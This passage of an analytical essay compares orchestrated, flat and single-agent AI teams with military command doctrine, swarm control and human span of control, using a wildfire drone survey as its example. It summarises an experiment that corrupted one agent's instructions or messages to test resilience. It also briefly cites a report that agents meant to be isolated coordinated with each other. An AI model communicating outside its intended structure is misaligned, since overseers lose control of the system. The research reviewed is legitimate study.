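The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all arrangements had the same instructions and tools. The table shows average success rates, with the change relative to one agent in brackets. The flat group's figure in the last row averages the published results for each model.

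| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Flat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |
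| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.4%) |

The flat group beat the orchestrator on four of the six kinds of task. The orchestrator led by only two points on financial analysis and one point on software repair. With each kind of task weighted equally, the single agent averages 45.5%, the orchestrator 44% and the flat group 46.1%. These averages are too close to support a general preference. Whether to use a team or a single agent matters far more than how the team is organized, and the right choice depends on the task.

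### Why planning suffers

In the planning tasks, an agent has to craft objects in Minecraft. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the orchestrated version, one worker researched the recipe, another checked which materials were available, and a third did the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the materials.

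Financial questions are easier to divide. One worker can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third studies the effects on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and didn't search widely enough.

A planning task is not what Simon called nearly decomposable, because each step changes the situation for the next. A single agent has its earlier steps in memory, while agents in a team have to learn about each other's steps from messages, which leave out details and use computation that could have gone into reasoning. Three drones can photograph three strips of forest at once, but three agents would gain little by dividing up the steps of landing one drone.

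The flat group lost 41.5% with no one in charge, so command was not the main cause of the losses. The independent agents lost 70%, and the mixed arrangement lost the least, at 39.1%.

A designer could try to predict such losses before building a team by checking whether each part of the task can be done without the results of the others. The complexity score that Kim and colleagues give each kind of task would be less informative. Financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft planning (0.419) have almost the same score. The scores were also based partly on how much teams had hurt performance, so they could not have predicted the results.

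The planning result is also easy to overgeneralise. The losses of 39% to 70% came from one set of Minecraft tasks, and the flat group also lost performance. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) nevertheless cites them as evidence about complex sequential reasoning, which it says makes up most deep scientific research, and then argues for fully decentralised groups.

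### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure can't be a ratio of failed tasks, because a single agent already failed more than half of them.

The large numbers are trace-level factors. They estimate, from records of each run, how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. A single agent has a factor of 1 by definition, and the flat group has a factor of 7.8. The task-level factor is the group's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's share. These factors were only about 1.1 to 1.3. If a single agent fails 50 tasks in 100, a group with a factor of 1.2 fails 60.

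The task-level factor matters more to a buyer who wants the work done, because the trace-level factor had no statistically significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups. Independent agents also have the highest factor, which is odd because they exchange no messages and had no coordination failures in a separate classification of errors.

That classification gives better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. The rate of errors from forgetting earlier information was 8.3% with an orchestrator, 11.2% in the flat group, where agents debated as equals, and 24.1% for independent agents. For logical contradictions, the rates were 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8%. The orchestrator's error rates were somewhat lower than the flat group's, but this did not lead to more completed tasks overall.

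### Limits of the comparison

The hierarchies in this experiment had no team leaders between the orchestrator and the workers. Kim and colleagues also tried groups of up to nine agents with two of the models, but still with a single layer of workers. The results therefore provide little evidence about longer chains of command, such as the eight levels of 4D/RCS.

The software repair and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so the margin of error for a single model is about 20 percentage points either way. The averages are more reliable, but a difference of one or two points between arrangements means very little.

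It is also unclear whether the arrangements had equal computing resources. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) at an average of 4,800 per trial. Yet they also report that one agent achieved about three times as much success per token as the orchestrated group, although the two had almost the same overall success rate. These claims conflict, because equal token use would have made success per token almost the same too. The limits on steps also differed. One agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers, each taking three steps in each of five rounds, could take 45 in total. If the teams did use more computation, their gains on financial analysis are less impressive and their losses on planning are worse.

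Kim and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model to predict how well each arrangement will perform. It explains about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, based on the language model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little predictive power.

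The full predictive model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it did worse with newer language models. It predicted that the mixed arrangement would be best for web browsing with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but that arrangement never came first. The orchestrator and the flat group tied when the agents used GPT-5.2, the flat group won with Gemini 3 Pro, and the orchestrator won with Gemini 3 Flash. Newer language models have already overtaken those in the main experiment, so its exact success rates are a poor guide to current systems.

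### Is it the command or the communication?

A group with an orchestrator differs from a flat group in at least two ways. All communication goes through the orchestrator, and the orchestrator makes the final decision. Kim and colleagues list the right to override workers as a separate feature of a system, but they didn't vary it independently of the communication structure. In their experiment, systems that communicated through a centre always had hierarchical control, and systems in which all the agents communicated with each other always used consensus.

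The experiment therefore can't show whether authority itself helps or hurts. A cleaner test would include one group in which all the agents talk to each other and one can overrule the rest, and another in which a central agent passes on messages but can't overrule anyone. The mixed arrangement comes close to the first group, but it allowed only limited messages between workers, and its orchestrator also divided up the task. It needed 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for the ordinary orchestrator, and had a slightly lower success rate.

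*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) treats control and communication as separate features. It distinguishes systems by whether the developer fixes the order of work, the agents decide it as they go, or a shared environment determines it. With the language model held constant, an unsuitable communication pattern reduced successful coordination in large groups from above 90% to below 30%. This is strong evidence that the pattern of communication matters, but the paper examines who decides what happens next, not whether a superior may overrule a subordinate.

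Orogat and colleagues also found that the choice of software framework could make a system more than 60 times slower than a direct request to the model. They built a minimal version of the same design and concluded that the delay came from how the framework was programmed. An experiment comparing two existing products may therefore measure the quality of their programming as well as their structure.

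Agents may also communicate in ways their designer didn't intend, so a system may not operate with the structure it was designed to have. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had coordinated with each other.

### What happens when one agent is faulty?

A hierarchy might still be worth using if it tolerates a faulty agent better than a flat group does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each system faulty without telling the others, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

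| Structure | Systems tested | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Two debaters with a judge; a team of four with a final critic | 5.5% |
| Flat | Two agents refining an answer together; one model playing several roles | 10.5% |
| Linear, with each agent passing work to the next | Two software teams with separate coders and testers | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of introducing errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one.

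However, the faulty agent never gave the final answer. In the hierarchies, it was a debater or a problem-solver, while the judge and the critic always worked properly. The experiment therefore shows that a sound superior can limit the damage from a bad subordinate. A bad superior might do more harm than a bad member of a flat group, but the experiment did not test this.

With only two systems per structure, the effects of the structure are also hard to separate from those of the particular products. One of the "flat" systems had an agent playing a user who repeatedly refined an assistant's work, so the two were not very equal. In the debate system, much of the protection may have come from having two agents answer the same question. Similarly, three drones that photograph the same strip can expose a faulty camera whether or not one of them is in command.

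Two remedies support this interpretation. Huang and colleagues let every agent challenge the messages it received, and added an inspector to review and correct messages. In the more vulnerable linear and flat systems, the two measures together recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. The inspector could correct the other agents' messages, but it didn't set their goals or assign their work. A designer may therefore get most of the protection of a hierarchy from good checks, without a full chain of command.

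### The orchestrator as a weak point

An orchestrator that reads all the workers' results can catch their errors, but its own errors affect every worker. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed failures in systems for research, programming, web browsing and document search, and attributed most of them to the orchestrator and 32.4% to individual workers.

In web-browsing tests, Kim and colleagues paired a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. The teams did better with the stronger model as the workers and the weaker one as the orchestrator than with the roles reversed. The advantage was two points with OpenAI's models and five with Google's and Anthropic's.

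The two findings are compatible, because a model that reasons well won't necessarily manage well. Zhu and colleagues found that models built for heavy reasoning often failed as orchestrators. They link this to the growing amount of information an orchestrator must track. A fire service with one especially capable model should therefore test it in both positions before using it as the mission planner.

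### Better organisation or more computing?

The strongest claims for orchestrators come from companies that build them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its lead agent with workers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research tests. It also reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results on one web-browsing test. The report is good evidence that a team can do more research than a single agent when money is no obstacle. But because the company did not compare its system with a flat group, the report is weak evidence that hierarchy caused the improvement.

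A fair comparison would give a single agent as much computation as the whole group. If three agents are each right 60% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote, the group is right 64.8% of the time. A single agent using the same total computation would be the better choice if its accuracy rose to 70%, but not if it rose only to 62%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) studies this choice mathematically, assuming that each increase in a single agent's computation improves it less than the last. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, which makes the group's advantage smaller than in this example.

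Recent experiments that control or record costs tend to favour single agents over teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) summarises several. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent was best or tied for best at every fixed reasoning budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, and that the teams cost up to ten times as much.

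A single agent can also gain some of the advantages of specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces specialised agents with a library of skills that one agent can use, and reports similar performance with far fewer tokens. The agent starts choosing the wrong skills when the library grows too large, especially if the skills are easy to confuse. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy of categories helps, but this hierarchy only organises one agent's skills and doesn't involve agents directing other agents.

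Teams look better when a machine can check each part of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, splitting each problem into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving more computation to a single copy of the team was worthwhile up to about 1,200 model calls, after which running a second copy was a better use of computation. For agents that worked in sequence, that point came after about 22 calls. Splitting problems into smaller goals let the team use a large budget productively, but this does not show that the team would beat a single agent on a small budget.

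### A test with customers

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that adding agents helps only while a single agent completes less than about 45% of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but this counted only the best of four team arrangements for each combination. The threshold is also uncertain. It is calculated by dividing one estimated effect by another. The first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

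Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that read and changed the company's records, and a third that gave advice about company policy. The single agent did all three jobs. They limited the number of tokens written in each conversation, based on the single agent's use, to keep the team from using more tokens than the single agent.

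The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic validity checks, and it tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. The rule predicted a benefit in two cases, but the team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points. Without the spending limit, the team at best tied in those cases and typically used 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the company's records, although preventing such changes was the main reason to expect extra checking to help.

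Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in the experiment. The orchestrator had no description of the records agent's tools, and the records agent did not carry out about three quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. They built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. The result is therefore strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against orchestrators in general. They also didn't test a flat group, so the experiment can't show whether one would have done better. They argue that a conversation needs a single agent to speak to the customer, and that a debate between replies would have changed the experiment too much.

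### Choosing a structure for each task

If no structure is best for everything, a system could choose one for each task. *AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) proposes a program that does this by listing the parts of a task and which parts need results from others. Agents work on all the parts at once if none depends on another, and in order if each depends on the one before. If the parts are closely linked and there are more than five, a lead agent takes charge. Most other tasks are done in stages, with several agents working at once in each stage.

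Yu reports that the program's results were 12% to 23% better than those of a fixed structure in tests on programming, scientific questions and document search. The models were fairly small and old, such as GPT-4o mini, and no independent group has confirmed the figures. The idea fits the contrast between financial analysis and Minecraft planning, but the program's four options include neither a flat group nor a single agent, so it would still divide the three short steps of a task like crafting the wall among several agents.

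## How does military command allocate decisions, and what have designers copied?

According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, most Western armies aspire to mission command. Under this approach, a superior states the purpose and limits of a task, and the subordinate chooses the method rather than following detailed orders.

### Command is not the same as control

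Armed forces distinguish command from control. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), associates command with deciding what to do and control with getting it done, which includes passing on decisions, organising the work and checking the results. According to War on the Rocks, the US Marine Corps treats control as feedback about the effects of an action. In the wildfire survey, the operator exercises command when she decides to map the northern sector first. A drone that reports a low battery contributes to control without commanding anyone.

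Most major forces have three levels of command. The strategic level sets objectives, allocates resources and imposes restrictions, but does not specify in detail how to use the forces. The operational level turns those objectives into concrete tasks, and the tactical level directs the units that carry them out. Staff officers also influence decisions at each level. An analyst narrows the commander's choice by selecting which options to present, much as the mission planner does when it shows the operator three plans out of two hundred.

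How much a commander delegates varies between services and countries. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that armies often delegate more than air forces, which have fewer assets to share out.

### From a Prussian order to NATO doctrine

Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* traces mission command to an order that Prince William, the regent of Prussia, issued in December 1858, warning superiors not to intervene too early. Officers who were never left alone would lose their enthusiasm and never learn independence, while their superiors would go on doing the jobs they had held before promotion. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, told a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general reminded the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

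In Prussia's wars between 1864 and 1871, junior officers often acted without waiting for orders, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. Critics known as "normal-tacticians" worried that units led in different ways could not fight together, so they wanted binding standard procedures. The field manual of 1888 favored independence. The German name for the practice, *Auftragstaktik*, appeared in the 1890s.

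Stahel rejects the idea of a golden age in which every German officer worked this way. He relies partly on a study by Marco Sigg, who found few examples at the lower levels of command. In a 1944 training document, officers were expected to follow their orders 95% of the time and deviate the other 5%. Higher commanders took much more freedom, and some used it to pursue their own plans against their superiors' intent.

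NATO defines mission command as centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* warns that this can sound as if subordinates are free only to carry out a plan. Even the Russian system of detailed command decentralises execution, so delegating execution alone would mean very little. On a stricter reading of the definition, a superior should centralise the intent and as little else as possible. US joint doctrine from 2013 likewise describes orders that focus on an operation's purpose and leave out the details of how to perform it.

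Doctrine does not always match practice. The US Army published a revised manual on mission command in 2019. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) praises the manual but argues that the army's actual style of command was becoming more detailed.

### Two orders for the same road

Suppose the operator wants to know whether people can escape the fire along the northern road. Here are two orders that the northern team leader might receive:

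| | Detailed order | Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not stated | The fire service must decide by 17:30 whether to send people out along the northern road |
| Task | Fly drone 1 along the road from the bridge to the quarry, with its heat camera on | Find out whether cars can get from the bridge to the quarry |
| Limits | Take off at 17:00 and fly at 60 metres, at 10 metres per second | Stay below 100 metres, and keep 30% of each battery for the flight home |
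| Resources | Drone 1 only | All four drones until 17:25 |
| Method | As stated | The team leader's choice |
| Reports | Send the pictures after landing | Report any obstruction at once, and ask before leaving the sector |

The detailed order would allow the same mistake. The mission order gives the team leader enough information to work out that a heat camera is the wrong instrument. It also provides a second drone to take ordinary pictures. But the leader's software must be able to make that inference, and a program that can only plan routes could not use the statement of purpose.

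The detailed order has advantages too. A helicopter pilot who reads it can tell that drone 1 should be 3 kilometres along the road at 17:05, and the operator can easily check whether the leader obeyed. Under the mission order, the operator has to judge whether the leader made sensible choices.

### A general principle or a remedy for bad radios?

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, argue that the US military, and the Army in particular, has mistaken one way of commanding for the best way. They describe mission command as a legacy of a time when a general could not send explicit orders throughout a battle. Its supporters argue that information is lost on the way up a hierarchy, so a distant commander will decide badly or late. The mission planner had the same problem when it chose the teams' heights from old or incomplete reports. The supporters' argument weakens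 as communications improve.

Hill and Niemi distinguish situational awareness (knowing what is happening) from situational understanding (knowing why it is happening and what to do). They argue that technology is making awareness easy to get, but that understanding is still rare and the person who has it may be far from the action. For example, when the Apollo 13 spacecraft failed, the astronauts needed engineers on the ground to help them devise an air filter.

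Their alternative, "flexive command", gives each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time for it to matter. It starts with four questions:

- How fast is the cycle of decisions, and can the commander control its pace?
- How complex are the problems?
- How costly is communication?
- What are the strategic and political consequences of failure?

Decisions tend to move to higher levels of command when the consequences are serious or the problem is difficult and unfamiliar, and to lower levels when the decision is urgent, communications are poor, or local details matter that reports don't capture. In the survey, the drones would therefore handle obstacle avoidance, and the operator would decide whether to abandon the mission. Hill and Niemi also expect automation to move control upwards, because a person at a low level of command could not process information fast enough to correct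 a coordinated group of robots.

However, better communications alone don't favour the centre. In the height example, the leaders did best when the planner forwarded its reports and let them decide. Hill and Niemi's argument therefore also depends on understanding being harder to pass on than information. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by noting that brilliant generals such as Hannibal and Napoleon are rare. They also admit that flexive command is a new concept with few specific recommendations.

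Defenders of mission command also dispute the premise about technology. An article in Small Wars Journal draws on a US Army training exercise to argue that digital command systems can produce a seamless but false picture of events. Officers then concentrate on the system, and subordinates show less initiative.

A separate reply is that mission command trains people as well as dividing up decisions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* argues that it builds the trust and initiative it depends on, and that an army can't create these once the fighting has started. If a commander made every decision while the radio worked, her subordinates would have had no practice at making decisions by the time it failed. Hill and Niemi respond to a related complaint, that officers resent micromanagement, by observing that defeat is worse for morale, but this doesn't address the need for practice.

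The history gives some support to both sides. The 1858 order justified independence by its effect on officers, so poor communications were not the only reason for granting it. Between the world wars, German officers debated whether radio had made independence less necessary, and Sigg's study of three divisions in the Second World War suggests that it had. Better communications, together with commanders who led from the front, left lower-ranking officers little room to act alone. Those divisions were mostly on the defensive, though, so the finding may not apply to other operations.

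The two sides partly agree, since *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* also recommends that commanders vary how much they centralise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *making mission command work in the real world* calls this ability "command and control agility" and cites the relief operation after the 2010 Haiti earthquake, in which commanders had to change their approach. The debate has continued in the journal that published Hill and Niemi's article, where Lythgoe's *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) argued against "hyper-decentralized command".

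### Who decides, who talks and who knows

The choice between centralising and delegating leaves out part of the picture. David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two researchers who study military command, describe an organisation along three dimensions:

- **Decision rights** can belong to one person or be spread among many.
- **Patterns of interaction** can follow the chain of command or let anyone talk to anyone.
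- **Distribution of information** can be narrow, with each person receiving only what a superior passes on, or broad.

A traditional hierarchy is near the first end of all three. An edge organisation, Alberts and Hayes's term for one that moves authority and information out to the people at its edges, is at the other end.

The dimensions can also vary separately. The mission planner could keep every decision while all twelve drones exchanged pictures, or the team leaders could choose their own routes with no information about the other teams. The second design delegates decisions without the information the leaders need to make them well. A mission order partly avoids this problem because it gives subordinates the purpose along with the choice of method.

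### Hierarchies and edge teams in the laboratory

Researchers have compared the two extremes using ELICIT, a computer game in which a team must uncover a fictional terrorist plot. According to the International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust*, a US Department of Defense research programme sponsored the game, which either people or software agents can play.

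Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, reported early results with human teams. Edge teams did better than hierarchical teams on some measures and in some conditions. Both kinds of team learned at the same rate, but the edge teams' results were more volatile. Teams that changed from a hierarchy to an edge organisation did as well as before or better, while those that changed in the other direction did worse at first and then recovered. Commanders who centralise in the middle of an operation may therefore find that their teams temporarily perform worse.

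Nissen and Leweling (2010), in *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations*, describe an experiment with 68 people in four teams of 17. Each team played four sessions of a game with 68 clues. Each player received two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, and no player could solve the plot alone.

In the hierarchy, a leader had four subleaders, each with three analysts. Each group worked on a different question about the plot, which were who was behind it, what the target was, where it was and when the attack would happen. The edge teams had no appointed leaders or groups. Two of the four teams could share only clues, while the other two could also send one another postcards with their best guesses.

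The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fastest or most accurate:

| What players could share | Edge, speed | Hierarchy, speed | Edge, accuracy | Hierarchy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues and guesses | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Clues only | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| All sessions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Overall, the edge teams were significantly faster than the hierarchical teams but not significantly more accurate. Their speed advantage came entirely from sessions in which players shared guesses. When players could share only clues, the hierarchical teams were slightly faster. Both kinds of team were more accurate when players shared guesses, but only the hierarchical teams were also slower.

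The experiment produced 210 usable answers, but they came from only four teams, and teammates who exchange clues don't produce independent results. The statistical tests treated each answer as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty. With clues only, one team always played as an edge organisation and another always played as a hierarchy, so any difference could be due to the people. Nissen and Leweling also left out players who never gave an answer. The players were mostly graduate students, although all had military or government experience.

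A more basic limitation is that every player submitted a separate answer, so the leader of the hierarchy could not decide the team's answer. The game therefore tested how people share information more than how they use authority. Like the experiments with orchestrators, it also changed both the pattern of communication and the chain of command.

### Four ways to direct a swarm

Engineers have copied parts of military organisation into groups of robots. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes four models of control, from the most centralised to the least. Here is how each could work in the survey:

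| Model | In the survey | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The planner collects all the data and gives every drone its task | Can find a good plan quickly | Needs a lot of communication, and a detailed plan may not survive a change in conditions |
| Hierarchical | The planner directs the team leaders, who direct their drones | Leaders can react locally | Still needs links between the layers |
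| Consensus | Drones vote or bid to settle who does what | Works with limited communication | Agreement may take several rounds |
| Emergent | Each drone responds to what its neighbours do | Needs no direct messages | The group's actions are hard to predict |

The hierarchical model copies military echelons most directly. Scharre calls its lower controllers "squad" agents and cites as an example computer strategy games in which separate programs handle squads, larger operations and the overall strategy. The 4D/RCS architecture for military vehicles goes further, with nodes from the battalion down to the motor.

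A design can also combine the models. A person might choose the strategy, a central program might coordinate the groups, and the robots in each group might respond to one another. Scharre suggests that the best swarm would switch models as conditions change, for instance by making decisions locally when the radio link becomes poor.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli based their survey on published research, 21 interviews and a discussion among 15 experts. They distinguish how orders reach the robots from how the robots then coordinate. Orders can go through one controller or several squad leaders, as in Scharre's first two models. A person can also broadcast a goal to the whole group or select a behaviour already stored in every robot, much like a military standard operating procedure. Voting and emergent coordination are ways to carry out an order, and in theory they can work with any of these arrangements.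 For example, a drone team could receive its task through a leader and still vote on which drone photographs each strip.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked no arrangement best on every measure. In their judgement, a single controller makes a group of robots more predictable, while broadcasting a goal makes the group better at surviving the loss of a robot. They had no military swarms in operational use to study.

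### Intent without understanding

Designers have also tried to give machines statements of intent. One expert in the UNIDIR survey suggested that people could tell firefighting robots to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and create a path for emergency vehicles. The robots would have to work out together what securing a perimeter involved. At the time, researchers had mostly succeeded with simpler instructions, such as searching an area for red objects, and programmers had to define "red object" in advance. Language models have since made it much easier for programs such as today's orchestrators to interpret ordinary sentences, though they can still misunderstand the purpose of an instruction.

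The limits in a mission order are easier to copy. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, its planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so no such plans existed, and the planners had to specify a box of airspace for the whole swarm instead.

In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that drone swarms should follow the Air Force's model of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. He contrasts this with drone light shows, in which one system directs every aircraft's position. He proposes giving each drone three rules based on a computer model of flocking birds: avoid collisions, match the others' velocity and stay close to them. The swarm could then keep flying without constant instructions, and Enloe believes its members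 could carry out mission-type orders.

The three rules cover only part of what such an order requires. They let a drone fly with its neighbours after it loses contact, but they don't help it interpret a purpose or recognise when an instruction no longer serves that purpose, as the Prussian staff officer was supposed to do. A flock following Enloe's rules could fly the length of the northern road together and pass over the fallen trees without reporting them.

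## Which reasons for a military hierarchy also hold for machines?

Designs that copy military ranks rest on an argument from analogy, though their designers seldom spell it out:

1. Armies are hierarchical for certain reasons.
2. Those reasons also hold for groups of machines.
3. Groups of machines should therefore be hierarchical too.

The second premise is the doubtful one, and each reason for a hierarchy needs to be tested separately. A captain has lieutenants partly because she can't watch two hundred soldiers at once, and partly because somebody has to be accountable if a soldier shoots a civilian. Only one of these reasons might hold for machines.

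A reason can hold for machines and still justify only part of a hierarchy. For example, it might support sorting drones into teams but not letting one drone overrule another. Even if none of the military reasons held, there might be other reasons to arrange machines in a hierarchy, such as the difficulty of working out good rules for agents that act on separate information.

### Limited attention

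In the interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), Scharre points out that an army fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not twenty. He thinks a person who gives robots their tasks one at a time has a similar limit, somewhere below ten robots.

The number of robots that one person can operate at once is called the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave an early equation for it, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use this version:

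fan-out = NT / IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. The ratio NT/IT is the number of other robots she can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot.

Suppose a drone in the wildfire survey can fly unattended for six minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time. Her fan-out is 6/1 + 1 = 7. To direct all twelve drones herself, she would need drones that could fly unattended for eleven minutes, or controls that cut each interaction to about 33 seconds. The span of control depends on the machines and controls as well as the person.

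The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots that don't affect one another's work. In a mixed team, every robot must be able to wait while the operator attends to the others. If six drones need a minute each and a seventh in thick smoke can wait only two minutes, the operator can't manage all seven.

Even the upper limit may be hard to reach. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models overestimate fan-out because they combine how long a robot can work alone with how long a person thinks it can. If the operator trusts her drones to work alone for only two minutes, she will check them every two minutes, and the formula then gives a fan-out of three.

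The best evidence for much larger spans comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of flying and ground robots through a mock town. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every few seconds from measurements such as heart rate, posture and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates exceeded the overload threshold, and the researchers conclude that one person can supervise a hundred robots.

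Some details of the study weaken this conclusion. There were only two commanders, both developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017. Other staff changed batteries and watched for accidents, and the two commanders worked together on the shift with the most physical robots. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from an average in a model of another task. Vision may well be the heaviest load for someone in a headset, so the true share of overload could be higher.

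The result is consistent with the fan-out formula, because the commander seldom directed robots one at a time. Instead, the commander started the phases of a prepared plan and gave groups tasks such as inspecting a building. A program called the dispatcher could then choose suitable robots nearby. Scharre had expected the size of a swarm to be "basically limitless" if a person could give it tasks as a single unit. OFFSET is therefore good evidence for putting a layer of software between a person and many robots, but weaker evidence for several ranks of robot leaders, since one central dispatcher served the whole swarm.

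A software supervisor doesn't get tired, but like a human commander, it can have too much to follow. Language models reason less well as their input gets longer, according to *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), so an orchestrator may benefit from leaving much of the reading to its workers.

Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, tested an orchestrator that answered questions from several agents as they worked. Given every agent's full record, it answered correctly 60% of the time with three agents and 21% with ten. Given the full record of only the agent that was asking, plus a short status note on each of the others, it answered correctly at least 90% of the time.

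The 21% is surprisingly low, because the ten records came to fewer than 3,000 tokens and the model could accept more than 200,000. The orchestrator probably mixed up the agents rather than running out of room. The agents in these tests followed scripts. When real language-model agents asked the questions, the advantage of showing one record at a time was 17 points with three agents and 20 with five.

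Patel's remedy keeps all the agents under one orchestrator instead of adding a layer of managers. The orchestrator attends to one agent at a time, and questions from the others wait unless they are urgent. The status notes averaged about 25 tokens, so notes on a thousand agents would take up an eighth of the model's context window. At the maximum length of 200 tokens, they would nearly fill it.

Planning a large job may be a tighter limit. *OrchBench* (2026) uses a simulation to score plans for dividing tasks among up to 100 agents. Claude's plans achieved 98% of the necessary information transfers with 500 tasks, but 44% with 1,000. *OptAgent* (2026), which concerns software for running buildings, suggests that future systems with hundreds of agents could group them into departments, each with a manager that passes on requests, but this design is untested.

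A wide span also makes the result depend heavily on one supervisor. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a small orchestrator that reasoned before answering scored about 23 on a test of general tasks, whether its workers were smaller than itself, the same size or four times larger. But in web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that the stronger model was more useful as a worker than as a supervisor, so how much the supervisor matters may depend on the task.

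Limited attention is a sound reason for layers when a person supervises many machines. It applies only partly to a software supervisor, which can have a limit of hundreds of machines, depending on how the designer arranges its information. A program that divides twelve drones among three sectors is far below that limit.

### Slow or broken communications

Armies put a leader in every small group partly because headquarters may be out of reach when something goes wrong. Robots have the same problem. The OFFSET robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station and lost contact from time to time.

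An army expects soldiers who lose contact to work out what to do from the mission and their commander's intent. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* contrasts these soldiers with Captor, a US naval mine from the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at them. Captor couldn't infer anything from its commander's intent, so the commander had to decide in advance where and when it was safe to use. Many drones are closer to Captor than to a soldier. The possibility of losing contact is a reason to give them authority, but only over decisions they can handle.

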